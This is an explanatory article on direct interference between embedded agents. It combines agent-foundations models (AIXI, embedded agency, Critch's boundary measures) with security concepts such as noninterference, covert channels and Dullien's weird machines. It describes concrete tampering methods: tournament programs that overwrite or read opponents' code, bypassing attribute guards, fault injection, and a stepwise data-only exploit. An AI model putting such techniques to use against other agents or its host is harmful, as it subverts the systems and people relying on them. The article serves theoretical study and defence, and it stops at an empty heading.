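# Direct interference between embedded agents

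## Agents with fixed channels and agents inside the world

Direct interference occurs when one agent reads or changes another agent's computation through the software and hardware that carry it out, rather than through the meaning of a permitted message or move. This software and hardware make up the agent's *substrate*. In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, including people, firms, chess programs and AI systems. A chess program that finds better moves than its opponent is competing with it, but one that alters the memory where the opponent stores the position of the pieces is interfering directly, and may win without playing any good moves.

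Direct interference between embedded agents belongs partly to agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they should reason, and partly to computer security, where researchers have studied for half a century how one program can interfere with another. David Manheim named the topic in 2018, when he observed that the standard models of rational agents leave it out. They do so because of how they connect an agent to its world.

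### The player at the controller

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the standard models through a character called Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only on the screen and affects it only with the controller. The game is a function that takes button presses and returns pixels. Alexei may not know which game he is playing, so he keeps every possible game in his head and rules out those that don't fit what he has seen. He never has to think about himself, because his brain is outside the game and nothing in the game can alter it. He can treat himself as an indivisible atom that never changes.

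The mathematical counterpart of Alexei is AIXI, an idealised learning agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI and its environment take turns. The agent sends out an action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the loop repeats. Each action may depend on the whole history so far, and each observation and reward may depend on that history plus the latest action. At step *k*, with *m* as the final step, AIXI chooses

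$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a program that could be the environment, *U* is a universal computer that runs it, and ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits. The last sum includes every program that would turn the given actions into exactly the given observations and rewards. Shorter programs get more weight, and ten extra bits make a program count about a thousand times less. The alternating maxima and sums cover every future step to the end, with each maximum choosing the agent's best option and each sum averaging over what the environment might return.

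The agent appears in this formula only as the "max" signs. No candidate environment *q* can contain the machine that works out those maxima, because the environments are computable and AIXI is not. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents *dualistic*, meaning that they are outside their environment and interact with it only in a fixed set of ways.

Dualism has a precise consequence for interference, which a little notation from Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, brings out. Write π for the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), ν for the environment, *e* for a percept (an observation plus a reward) and *h* for the history. The probability of a whole history is then a product of two kinds of factor:

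$$\nu^{\pi}(h_{1:t}) = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \pi(a_i \mid h_{<i})\;\nu(e_i \mid h_{<i}\,a_i)$$

The environment affects the agent only through *h*, the record of past actions and percepts. A threat or a lie can enter *h* as a percept and change which action π selects. The model cannot represent π being replaced with another rule at step 50, because the same π appears in every factor. Wyeth and Hutter describe AIXI as a "Cartesian dualist" whose policy nothing in the environment ever overwrites. A modeller can represent some tampering in ν, for instance by having the environment ignore the agent's actions from step 50 on, but the agent still uses π to select those actions.

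### Emmy, who is part of the game

Demski and Garrabrant's second character, Emmy, lives inside the environment she is trying to influence. She has no function to feed inputs into. She has only a world that contains her, and which action she takes is one more fact about that world. They list four features of *embedded* agents like her:

- they have no well-defined input and output channels;
- they are smaller than their environment;
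- they can reason about themselves and improve themselves;
- they consist of parts similar to those of the environment.

The four features depend on one another. Emmy can improve herself because she has parts, and a world much larger than she is may hold copies of her, which leaves no simple way to define her output. The last feature matters most for interference, because anything that can rearrange the rest of the environment, including another agent, can in principle rearrange Emmy. Demski and Garrabrant warn of threats to Emmy from within, such as a subroutine that begins to pursue its own goal. The four research problems they draw from the list (decision theory, world-models, delegation to successors, subsystem alignment) don't include tampering by another agent, although the possibility follows from the same premises.

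*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) formalizes an agent like Emmy. Separate parts of the environment's state hold the agent's input *x*, its output *y*, and its internal state θ. At each step the agent produces *y* = π(*x*; θ) and updates its internal state to θ′ = *u*(*x*; θ). The internal state has a finite size, which limits the agent's memory and computing capacity. Another process would interfere directly if it wrote to θ without going through *x*, or read θ itself instead of the output *y*. The update rule *u* does not allow for such a write. But θ is part of the environment's state, so excluding other processes from it is an assumption about the environment that could be false, and one that AIXI does not need.

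It is unclear how much of the theory still holds without the assumption. Wyeth and Hutter discuss a proposal by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring in which the agent, at the extreme, is just a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. They grant that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) stays closer to the standard loop. It merges actions and observations into one joint process that takes no input from outside. This removes the external player, but the process is still a sequence of actions and observations and does not record what happens to the memory behind them.

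Other recent work on embedded agents concerns prediction more than tampering. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) replaces the environment in AIXI's hypotheses with a "universe" that also contains the agent. Its agents predict their own actions along with everything else, so they can treat their own decisions as evidence about what a similar agent will decide. This lets two identical copies cooperate, without access to each other's memory, where both would defect under classical game theory.

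### Manheim's observation

Near the end of a short essay on how multi-agent systems fail, Manheim briefly described a class of problem that embedded agents face and traditional "dichotomous" agents (his word for dualistic ones) do not. He called it direct interference, and his example was an agent that hacks the software another agent is running on. He added that this cannot easily happen across a *defined channel*, meaning a route of influence explicitly listed in the model or design of an interaction, like Alexei's screen and controller.

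This claim is close to true by definition for models, because a formula without a term for the agent's machinery cannot represent an attack on it. The claim is weaker for real systems, and Manheim immediately qualified it. He noted that attackers do break in through defined channels, because engineers keep building Turing-complete languages, in which a sender can write any program, into their communication interfaces. A boundary drawn in the diagram may therefore not exist in the machine. Manheim did not formally define interference or list its forms, and both are easiest to work out from a concrete case.

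### Two programs on one computer

Suppose two programs, A and B, play a repeated prisoner's dilemma on a single computer, each choosing to cooperate or defect in every round. If both cooperate, each scores 3; if both defect, each scores 1; if only one defects, it scores 5 and its opponent scores 0. *An Open Framework for the Reproducible Study of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) gives these as the values that researchers often use. In a single round, defecting scores more whatever the other program does. Over repeated rounds, cooperating can score more, because a program can punish its opponent for defecting earlier. Suppose B plays Grudger, a strategy that cooperates until its opponent defects once and then always defects. Over 200 rounds against B, A scores 600 points if it always cooperates and 204 if it always defects.

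The model contains two moves per program, a payoff table and a history of play. On the computer, A and B also share memory, take turns on the processor, can consult the same clock and draw on one power supply. Apart from the exchange of moves, the model assumes what security researchers call *noninterference*, which means that nothing one party does affects anything another party can observe, but the hardware does not guarantee this by itself.

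Axelrod, an open-source Python library for such tournaments described by Knight and colleagues, includes programs that take advantage of this. It is named after the political scientist whose tournaments began the field in 1980. The library labels each strategy by whether it inspects its opponent's source code, manipulates that code or manipulates its opponent's state. None of these labels is true for Grudger, but one is true for a strategy named Mind Controller. On its turn, Mind Controller replaces the opponent's decision rule with a function that always returns "cooperate", and then it defects. Once the replacement is in place, Mind Controller scores 5 points a round against B, up to 1,000 over the match, while B scores nothing, a result that no strategy limited to the two moves can achieve against Grudger.

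### Five routes

Mind Controller is an example of **overwriting**, in which one program changes another's code or data in memory that both can access. Defences at this level can often be bypassed. Mind Warper, a variant in the same Axelrod module, blocks ordinary attempts to assign it a new decision rule. Another variant, Mind Bender, bypasses this check by writing directly to the internal table where Python stores an object's attributes.

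An agent can send **malformed input** through the channel that the design already provides, without access to the other program's memory. Suppose B expects a single letter, C or D, and A sends four thousand characters. If B's code copies them without checking the length, the surplus may overwrite B's record of past defections. This is an *exploit*, an interaction that makes an implementation do something its intended design does not allow. It puts B into a *weird state*, a machine state that matches neither a state of the intended program nor a normal step between such states. Bratus, Darley and colleagues (2014), in *Beyond Planted Bugs in “Trusting Trust”*, argue that a mixture of bugs and features will sooner or later turn any code that takes arbitrary input from the internet into an engine for running hostile inputs. This kind of attack is the reason for Manheim's caveat. *The Halting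 Problems of Network Stack*, from the LangSec school of security research, advises designers to keep their input languages simple, because no general procedure can decide which inputs are valid in a sufficiently powerful language.

In the third route, **leakage**, A learns something that B's moves have not revealed, without changing anything in B. A can do this crudely by reading memory. Geller, a player in the library, calls its opponent's decision function to see the coming move and plays accordingly; a comment in Axelrod's code describes this as "almost certainly cheating". A can also do it more subtly, from physical traces. If B takes longer to answer when it has a long history to search, A can time the answer on their shared clock and get a hint about B's strategy. B's response time is then a *side channel*, an unintended physical or timing effect of a computation that reveals information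 about it. A *covert channel* is a shared resource that two programs deliberately use to pass messages, though nobody meant it for communication.

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes the problem of running a program so that it cannot pass on what it learns. Everyday features of a computer can leak this information. Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, lists system load, locks and power consumption among the possible covert channels. A leak does not require a bug, because a covert channel is typically a side effect of trusted software working properly, according to *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*.

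**Induced faults** are hardware errors that A causes. A might load the memory or the power supply so heavily that a bit in B's memory flips. Security researchers call this *fault injection* when it is deliberate. Suppose A defects once, raising B's count of defections from 0 to 1. If a fault resets the count to 0, B cooperates again. B's code is intact and B still follows its rule, but the record it uses is now false. Unlike overwriting, inducing a fault doesn't require permission to write to B's memory.

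The last kind of interference is **control by a host**, a system or agent that carries out another agent's computation. The operating system and the program that runs the tournament are both hosts to the two players. Either host can pause B, copy it, rewrite it or rerun it from an earlier point, even if B has no flaw to exploit. (Manheim uses "goal co-option" for one form of this, in which an opponent controls the system its victim runs on.) A player can also briefly become a host. The library's Mind Reader simulates rounds against its opponent to find out whether defecting would be punished, and only then chooses a real move. According to the comment at the top of Axelrod's file, the players in it do not obey the standard rules of the game.

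The maintainers eventually removed the "cheating strategies" from Axelrod in version 4.11.0, according to its release notes. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of axelrod* dates that version to 2021. Excluding these players solves the problem for a tournament whose organisers can read every entry, but the remaining players still share memory.

### Persuasion, bluffing and hard competition

A program can do a great deal of damage without interfering directly with its opponent. Knight and colleagues report that extortionate strategies, which follow the rules, outscore their opponents in many individual matches, though they do less well in the overall ranking. Two other strategies, Back Stabber and Double Crosser, do well partly because they have access to the length of the game. A program with that information could cooperate until its partner relies on it, then defect at the very end, which is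 the closest thing to a bluff in a game with two moves. In each case the victim's rule may be a poor one, but it still takes in permitted moves and responds as its author designed it to.

Persuasion fits the same description. If the game includes a message line, A can use it to send B a promise to cooperate. If B weighs the promise and believes it, A has influenced B through the meaning of the message, even if the promise is a lie. If A instead uses the same line to send a message that contains no promise and affects B because it is too long for B's memory, A has interfered with B.

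One rough check is to imagine the two strategies playing by post, exchanging only cards marked C or D. Extortion and the late betrayal would work just as well, as would a false promise if the rules allowed letters. But Mind Controller could not overwrite its opponent, and Geller would have to guess its opponent's move.

What counts as interference also depends on which channels the model includes. Meulemans and colleagues point to game theory research in which each player receives its opponent's source code as part of the game. Reading the code is then a legitimate way to decide whether to cooperate, whereas in the standard repeated game it is Geller's cheat.

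## How to tell interference from ordinary influence

Every move in a game changes the other player. When program A defects, B's count of defections goes from 0 to 1, and B plays differently for the rest of the match. Mind Controller also changes B's memory and later play. If direct interference meant any change to another agent's internal state, A would interfere with B just by playing, as would anyone who holds a conversation. A definition therefore has to specify which changes count as interference. The postal check can identify them only if the person using it already knows what may be written on the cards.

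Two formal definitions might work better, one from computer security and one from agent foundations. The first compares two runs of the same machine, with and without one party's inputs. The second measures how much information crosses a boundary drawn around an agent.

### Comparing two runs

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, describe a computer as a machine with a set of users. Each user sends commands, each command takes the machine from one state to the next, and an output function gives what each user sees in each state. A history *w* is a list of pairs, each consisting of a user and a command. One group of users, *G*, does not interfere with another group, *G′*, when

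$$\mathrm{view}_u(w)=\mathrm{view}_u(\mathrm{purge}_G(w))\quad\text{for every history } w \text{ and every user } u \text{ in } G'$$

Here view<sub>*u*</sub>(*w*) is what user *u* sees after the machine runs the command history *w* from its initial state, and purge<sub>*G*</sub>(*w*) is that history with all of *G*'s commands deleted. If anyone in *G′* can tell the two runs apart, even for a single history, then *G* interferes with *G′*. Goguen and Meseguer give the example of a file that did not exist at the start. If the commands that create, write, modify and delete it do not interfere with user *u*, then *u* must always get the answer that there is no such file, whatever other users have done with it.

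The formula covers both halves of direct interference. If A does not interfere with B, nothing A does can change what B sees, which rules out overwriting. The formula also rules out leaks from B to A, such as B's response time, when B does not interfere with A. Both results depend on Goguen and Meseguer's assumption that the output function captures everything users can observe about the machine, so a modeller who leaves timing out of that function will not find a timing leak.

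Mind Controller shows that it also matters where the modeller puts B. If B is a user at a terminal, outside the machine, then no command can reach B's decision rule, and B is as safe as Alexei at his controller. But Goguen and Meseguer allow the machine's state to include users' programs and a process to count as a user. So a modeller can store B's rule and record in the state and make them part of B's view. An overwrite then changes what B sees, and the test detects it.

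Geller is harder to detect. It reads B's decision rule, and if B's code was in memory before the history began, B never issued a command that the test could delete, so Geller sees the same thing in both runs. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, note that researchers use "noninterference" in two somewhat different senses, one that protects the occurrence of secret events and one that protects secret data. The version for data asks whether A would see the same thing if B held a different secret. Geller fails this test because it would get a different answer from reading a program that always defects than from reading Grudger. McLean, in *Security Models and Information Flow*, reached the related conclusion that a proper treatment of causes has to include programs among a system's explicit inputs.

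### Exceptions for permitted messages

The formula counts legal moves as interference even when both programs play honestly. If A defects in the first round, B's record contains one defection, but if A's move is deleted from the history, the record contains none. A machine that satisfied the formula in both directions therefore could not host the game. Aircraft designers have the same problem. *A Model of Cooperative Noninterference for Integrated Modular Avionics* (Di Vito, 1999) describes flight programs that share one computer and must not disturb one another, but that also routinely cooperate, so designers cannot enforce strict separation.

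Goguen and Meseguer anticipated this and allowed the test to apply to only some commands. If *M* is the set of legal moves, the test can require only that A's commands outside *M* make no difference to B. Suppose Mind Controller overwrites B's rule and then defects. The test deletes the overwrite but keeps the defection, so B keeps its original rule, and the difference between the two runs exposes the attack. Extortion and a betrayal in the last round use only legal moves, so both pass, as they should. Goguen and Meseguer also allowed conditions on the history. For example, a user's command may be required to have no effect until someone with the authority to do so has passed on the right to use it. Under a condition like this, B could give A access to its memory, and A's later use of that access would not count as a breach.

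A list of permitted commands works when A acts on B directly, but usually something sits between them. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) shows why this matters, using a controller that encrypts network traffic as its main example. Messages arrive in plain text on the "Red" side. Their bodies go through an encryption device, while their headers bypass it because the network's switches have to read them. The "Black" side reassembles the messages and sends them out. A rule that Red must not interfere with Black is too strong, since Black would then have nothing to send. Without the rule, Red could pass plain text directly to Black.

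The designer wants an *intransitive* policy, under which Red may influence the encryption device and the device may influence Black, but Red may not influence Black directly. Rushby credits Haigh and Young with the first satisfactory treatment of such policies. The test for such policies deletes fewer actions. It keeps an action by Red if permitted steps later in the history could have carried its effect to Black, and deletes it otherwise.

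The tournament has the same structure, because a tournament program takes each player's move and shows it to the other. A may influence the program, and the program may influence B. Suppose A submits a defection, the program records it, and B looks at the record. The test keeps A's move because the program acted after it, so the machine passes on this history. Now suppose A writes directly to B's record and B looks. The program takes no step after the write, so the test deletes the write, B's view changes, and the machine fails. A can't avoid this failure by waiting for the program to act, because the machine must pass on every history, including the one where the program does nothing after the write.

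Intransitive noninterference specifies who may pass influence to whom. Rushby notes that what the intermediary does with that influence is a separate problem. For example, a tournament program satisfies the policy whether it forwards four thousand characters to B or rejects everything except a single letter.

Research on *declassification*, the deliberate release of secret information, studies what the exceptions should allow. Some release is unavoidable, since even a failed password check reveals that the guess was wrong. Sabelfeld and Sands sort declassification policies by what a system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens and when. A policy that covers only one of these can leave a gap. In their example, a shop's log may record at most four digits of a credit card number. If the rule does not settle who picks the digits, an attacker can ask for different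 ones at each purchase and collect the whole number.

Geller exploits a gap of this kind. B must eventually reveal its next move, so suppose a policy allows that move to be revealed but keeps the rest of B's rule and record secret. One such policy, *delimited release*, lets the programmer mark certain expressions as "escape hatches". A program passes if any two starting states that agree on the public data and on the values of the escape hatches lead to the same public results. With B's next move as the escape hatch, Geller passes because it learns only that move. But Geller learns the move before choosing its own, and only a policy about *when* information is released can rule that out. Mind Reader would fail even delimited release, because it simulates what B would do after moves that A may never make.

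Escape hatches can also release more than the programmer meant. Suppose each secret has a different encrypted form, and a programmer marks that form as safe to release. Two states with the same encrypted form must then hold the same secret, so a program that prints the secret itself passes the test. Sabelfeld and Sands point out that the model does not cover encryption that is hard to reverse in practice. The definition considers which information is released, but not how hard it would be to recover.

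### Measuring what gets past a boundary

The second definition builds the exception for permitted channels into the description of the agent. Andrew Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022) divides the state of the world at each moment into four parts. The *viscera*, *V*, are the inside of a system. The *active boundary*, *A*, is the part of its surface that the inside mainly controls, and can be read as the system's actions. The *passive boundary*, *P*, is the part that the outside mainly controls, which amounts to the system's perceptions. Everything else is the environment, *E*. (This *A* is unrelated to program A.) For program B, *V* would be its rule and its record, *A* the move it announces, and *P* the place where its opponent's move arrives. Program A and the rest of the computer belong to *E*.

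Ideally all influence would go inward through *P* and outward through *A*. *A* and *P* together would then form a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that makes the inside and the outside independent of each other once their values are known. Critch expects this to hold only approximately in the real world, so he measures the departures from it. *Infiltration* is

$$\mathrm{Infil}(\phi):=\mathrm{Agg}_{t\ge 0}\; I\big((V_{t+1},A_{t+1});\,E_t \,\big|\, V_t,A_t,P_t\big)$$

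and *exfiltration* is

$$\mathrm{Exfil}(\phi):=\mathrm{Agg}_{t\ge 0}\; I\big((P_{t+1},E_{t+1});\,V_t \,\big|\, A_t,P_t,E_t\big)$$

*I* is conditional mutual information, the number of bits of information one variable gives about another when the variables after the vertical bar are already known. So infiltration measures how much the environment's present state helps predict the system's next inner state and action, beyond what can be predicted from the system's own present state and perceptions. Agg combines the values for all time steps, for instance by taking their average or maximum, and φ is a probability distribution over histories of the world.

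An honest defection scores zero because it reaches *P* first and *V* a step later, so once *P* is known, *E* gives no further information about *V*. An overwrite can count as infiltration because it goes directly from *E* to *V*. A timing leak can count as exfiltration because it goes from *V* to *E* without passing through *A*.

A case with single bits shows how the measure behaves. Suppose that at each step *V* copies the bit in *P*, and *A* never changes. *E* holds a fresh random bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1 and independent of everything else. When *E* is 0 the copy is faithful. When *E* is 1, something in the environment flips the copy with probability *q*. Write *h*(*x*) for the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with probability *x*. Someone who doesn't know *E* expects a flip with probability *q*/2. Someone who does know it is certain of a faithful copy half the time and expects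 a flip with probability *q* the other half. Infiltration at each step is the difference:

$$h(q/2)-\tfrac{1}{2}h(q)$$

At *q* = 0 the environment never changes the copy, so infiltration is 0 bits. At *q* = 0.5 infiltration is about 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits. At *q* = 1 the copy is wrong exactly when *E* is 1, so infiltration is 1 bit.

The choice of Agg can change the conclusion. Suppose the flip is possible in only one round out of 200, and is certain in that round when *E* is 1. The average is then 0.005 bits, but the maximum is 1 bit. The maximum is more informative for Grudger, since one false entry in its record can decide the match. Neither figure measures harm, because a bit in B's record of defections counts the same as a bit in an unused part of its memory.

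Infiltration can also occur without a violation. Critch's full definition of a living system requires that its boundary and viscera carry out a decision process that keeps the system going. He represents this process as a rule that predicts the next *V* and *A* from the present *V*, *A* and *P*, and the rule can be perfectly accurate only if infiltration is zero. But he also describes two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. If each organism's own decision process led it to open its membrane, the DNA crossed both boundaries without violating either. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, which explains Critch's idea for a wider audience, equates boundary violations with infiltration across a human's Markov blanket, so its definition counts surgery as a violation even when the patient consents. Critch's version avoids this, but it requires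 judging whether the system's own decision process was still in control when the boundary opened.

### Where the boundary is

The formulas assume that someone has already decided what belongs to *V* and what to *E*, which is difficult for an agent that moves. Abram Demski's *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023) presents an argument by Sam Eisenstat that Markov blankets can't pick out such an agent. In its usual form, a Markov blanket is a set of nodes in a graph of causes and effects. Suppose each node stands for one place at one time, and a grasshopper jumps left or right depending on what it hears. No fixed set of nodes encloses the whole grasshopper and nothing else, because the nodes it will occupy depend on which way it jumps. Observing the jump doesn't help, because a blanket is a property of the whole probability model before any values are known. A modeller could add a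 node that means "the grasshopper, wherever it is", but would then have already identified the agent that the blanket was meant to find.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that this uses too narrow a notion of a blanket. A blanket can be any random variable that makes the inside and the outside independent, not only a set of nodes. The temperature of the grasshopper's skin is such a variable, wherever the skin is. Demski then withdrew the argument and added a note that it had unnecessarily assumed that blankets must relate neatly to a causal model.

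Some questions remained after the withdrawal. Wentworth granted that the simplest version of the idea lacks an account of where the agent is. Demski answered that with the more general blankets, a variable may have no tie to a causal graph, and then it may not make sense to talk about inputs and outputs, which Critch needs. Another commenter pointed out that Critch defines the boundary as a function of the world's state, so it can move when the world changes. Demski doubted that such a boundary is still a Markov blanket in the strict sense.

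Software agents can also move, since an operating system may shift B's record from one part of memory to another. A modeller can track the record by defining *V* as whatever the system's tables list as B's. This is Wentworth's solution, and it works as long as the tables are right, but whoever controls the tables can also change what counts as B.

A different criticism is that the boundary may exist only in the model. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues make this criticism of the neuroscientist Karl Friston, whose free energy principle treats living things as systems that keep going by minimising a quantity related to how much their sensations surprise them. Friston and his followers use Markov blankets to mark where an organism ends. Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are properties of a statistical model that scientists can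 use to identify variables they can ignore, from "Friston blankets", which are meant to be physical boundaries. They argue that the mathematics supports only the first kind, and that the case for the second rests mostly on further premises about reality.

Critch disagrees with Friston on several points. For instance, he thinks many organisms settle for good enough and don't minimise anything. But he hopes that boundaries have a relatively objective meaning, which different observers could verify and agree to respect, and the criticism applies to that hope. A defender can reply that nobody should expect a theory of agents to produce one correct boundary for each agent.

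The answer matters less for direct interference, because a tournament organiser can declare which parts of memory belong to B and measure what crosses that line. The verdict then depends on the declaration. For example, if the organiser treats the table where Python stores B's attributes as part of *P*, Mind Bender's write to that table counts as a perception, and infiltration is zero.

### Which histories to count

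Infiltration depends on φ, the distribution over histories, so it can fall as interference becomes more frequent. In the single-bit case with *q* = 1, the environment flips the copy whenever *E* is 1. Infiltration is 1 bit when *E* is 1 half the time, but only 0.08 bits when *E* is 1 in 99 percent of steps. When *E* is always 1, every copy is wrong, yet infiltration is zero because *E* never varies and observing it adds no information. An attacker that always interferes therefore gets the same score as no attacker. The same is true of Mind Controller in any collection of matches where it is B's only opponent.

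The obvious remedy is to use a more varied set of histories that also includes matches against honest opponents, but someone has to choose that set. Almost any boundary scores close to zero if very little happens in the histories, and no boundary holds for long if disasters dominate them. Critch's definition does not determine which set is right, although one could argue that the actual world supplies a true distribution.

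Some researchers would replace the statistics with *interventions*, in the sense of Judea Pearl's theory of causation. An experimenter sets *E* to 0, then to 1, keeps *V*, *A* and *P* the same, and checks whether the next *V* differs. At *q* = 1 the next *V* does differ, however often *E* would have been 1 without the experimenter. Goguen and Meseguer's test is close to this, because it removes A's commands and compares the results, however likely A was to send them. Their test would detect Mind Controller's interference in a tournament where Mind Controller always attacks. But the experimenter still has to choose which interventions to try. Cutting the power would change *V* in any computer, but this wouldn't show that the computer gives its programs no protection.

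Statistics can also suggest interference where there is none. If *V*, *A*, *P* and *E* include everything in the world, as Critch requires, then positive infiltration means that the environment affected the system by some route around *P*. A real observer records much less and can miss a common cause. For example, two programs that both slow down when the room gets hot will show related timings, although neither affects the other. McLean makes a similar distinction when he argues that Nondeducibility, an earlier security model, is a theory of information *sharing* and not of information flow.

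### Harm that comes in through the senses

The most serious gap for studying interference is that infiltration is zero for anything an agent takes in through *P*. An honest promise, a lie and a four-thousand-character message that spills over B's record all arrive in *P*, and in each case B's next state depends only on its present state and what is in *P*. Infiltration therefore distinguishes overwriting from persuasion, but not persuasion from malformed input. The same ambiguity exists in living cells, where a virus often gets in because the cell's own machinery takes it up, much as it takes up nutrients.

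One commenter on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* wrote that a guarantee covering every route except the known attack surface "doesn't help very much". The commenter added that an agent might even build the hostile program itself, by modelling a hostile environment in enough detail for the model to take over. The commenter proposed a drastic remedy of running a computation that takes no input, possibly until it is capable enough to handle some.

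Critch's decision rule suggests a milder repair, though he does not use it this way. For him the rule is whichever one describes the system well, so a corrupted B gets a new rule. The modeller could instead fix the rule as the one B's author intended and measure how far B departs from it. A version of B that weighs promises still follows its rule when it believes a false one. If an oversized message resets another version's count of defections, that version departs from its rule, even though infiltration is zero. Like the definition of an exploit, this measure compares a design with its implementation.

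The repair requires a design for comparison, which a tournament program has, at least in its author's mind. People have no such design, so the comparison cannot settle whether an unusually effective advertisement persuades its audience or bypasses their judgement.

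## Exploits that enter through a permitted channel

A malformed message can give its sender control over the program that reads it, but whether it has done so depends on what the program was designed to do. *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (Dullien, 2017) gives an exact way to compare a program with its design.

### The machine the programmer had in mind

Dullien treats every piece of software as an attempt to build an *intended finite-state machine*. This machine has a finite set of states, a starting state, and rules that give the next state and output for each combination of state and input. Grudger, for example, needs only two states, cooperating and defecting. It moves from cooperating to defecting when its opponent plays D, and no input moves it back.

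The intended machine usually exists only in the programmer's head. The programmer has a general-purpose processor, and writes a program that makes the processor emulate the machine. One state of the design can correspond to many states of the processor, since the same data can sit in different places in memory. Many other processor states correspond to nothing in the design. Dullien divides the full set of processor states into three groups that don't overlap:

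$$Q_{\text{cpu}} = Q_{\text{sane}} \cup Q_{\text{trans}} \cup Q_{\text{weird}}$$

A *sane* state represents some state of the intended machine. A *transitory* state occurs partway through an intended step and must lead to the proper end of that step, whatever input arrives in the meantime and before the program outputs anything. Every other state is *weird*. These definitions depend on the design, and Dullien argues that nobody can define a software flaw without considering what a bug-free version would have done.

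A program can enter a weird state because its author made a mistake, the hardware failed, or the stored copy of the program was corrupted. It may then keep running, applying its usual steps to memory contents that its author never planned for. Each new input triggers one of these steps, so whoever supplies the inputs can choose the order in which the steps run. In Dullien's words, "Sending input is the same thing as programming." The result is a *weird machine*, an unintended computer that an attacker programs by sending it messages. *What are Weird Machines?* traces the name to a 2009 talk.

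Dullien defines exploitation as three steps. The attacker picks a suitable sane state to start from, moves the processor into a weird state, and programs the weird machine until it violates a *security property*, a statement about the intended machine that its designer relies on. The attacker can't choose the weird machine's instruction set, which depends on the program and the weird state and may be very awkward to use. This makes it hard to predict what someone can do with a given bug. Dullien lists cases, including a flaw in the Apache web server, in which many experts thought a memory error was harmless until somebody exploited it.

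### One flipped bit in a small server

Dullien's example is a server that stores up to 5,000 password-secret pairs. Each password and each secret is a nonzero 32-bit number. When a user sends a pair with a new password, the server stores it. If the password is already stored, the server prints the matching secret and deletes the stored pair. A user can therefore retrieve a secret by sending its password along with any other number.

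The security property takes the form of a game. The attacker sends the server as many messages as they like. A defender then picks a password and a secret at random and stores them. The attacker sends more messages, and wins if the server ever prints the defender's secret. If the attacker sends *n* messages in total, the server is secure when

$$P(\text{the attacker obtains the secret}) \le \frac{n}{2^{32}}$$

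So the attacker can do no better than guess a new password with every message. With a million messages, their chance of success is at most about 1 in 4,300.

Dullien wrote two programs for this server, both for a simple imaginary computer with 65,536 memory cells. One keeps the pairs in a flat array, a row of about 10,000 cells that it searches from the beginning. The other keeps them in linked lists, where each pair has an extra cell, called a pointer, that holds the address of the next pair. The linked lists are more efficient because the program does not search empty slots.

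After the defender has stored the secret, the attacker may also pause the program once, at any moment, flip a single bit of their choice in memory and let the program continue. They may not change the first seven cells, which represent the processor's registers and hold the values that the program is working with. The flip represents whatever bug or hardware fault a real attacker would use. Dullien deliberately makes this attacker unrealistically strong, because a program that resists them will also resist weaker ones.

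The linked-list version fails because a pointer is an ordinary number in memory, so the attacker can flip its last bit and make it point one cell too far. The program then reads a shifted record, with one of the attacker's own secrets in place of the password, a pointer in place of the secret, and the defender's password in place of the pointer. The attacker sends their own secret as the password. The program prints the next cell and then deletes the record, which writes a list address into the cell that should hold the pointer. This overwrites the defender's password with a number the attacker can predict. The attacker sends that number as a password and receives the defender's secret. The attack takes nine messages, whereas nine guesses at the password would have about a two-in-a-billion chance of succeeding.

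Each of the nine messages is a well-formed pair that the design allows, and the program never runs an instruction out of order. Many defences enforce *control-flow integrity*, which restricts a program to jumps its author intended. They would not detect this attack because it changes only data.

The flat-array version stays secure despite the flip. Dullien lists five possible effects. Three lead to sane states, in which a password has changed, a secret has changed, or a slot has been freed because its password became zero. An attacker who knows the pair's password could achieve the same with ordinary messages, for instance by retrieving the pair and storing an altered one. An attacker who doesn't know the password won't know the altered password either. The other two effects produce weird states, in which two pairs have the same password or a stored secret is zero. The resulting weird machines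 can do very little, because after any further message the program either stays in the same kind of state or returns to a sane one, and it prints nothing that an attacker couldn't have obtained without the flip.

Imitating the flip with ordinary messages can require filling up to 4,999 slots with dummy pairs and emptying them again, which Dullien rounds up to 10,000 extra messages. The flip is therefore worth at most 10,000 extra guesses:

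$$P(\text{the attacker obtains the secret}) \le \frac{n + 10{,}000}{2^{32}}$$

The extra term adds about 1 chance in 430,000. Dullien concludes that the attacker cannot gain even one bit of advantage, but for attacks of fewer than 10,000 messages his argument supports only this weaker bound. He also assumes without proof that the flat-array version is secure when nobody flips a bit, and he leaves readers to check the list of five effects against the code.

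The data structure determines the outcome because the two programs use stored numbers differently. The flat-array program computes every address in the registers and only compares or prints the numbers stored at those addresses. The linked-list program uses some of the stored numbers as addresses, so changing one number can change what the program does with many others. The flat array's advantage might disappear if the attacker could also flip bits in the registers, where that program keeps its place in the array.

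The proof covers only the property in the game, which concerns secrecy. The attacker can still flip a bit of the defender's secret, causing the defender to retrieve the wrong number. This is direct interference, but it does not break the property. Grudger needs its record to be correct but does not need it to be secret, so a proof like Dullien's would not protect it.

### Exploits as faulty translation

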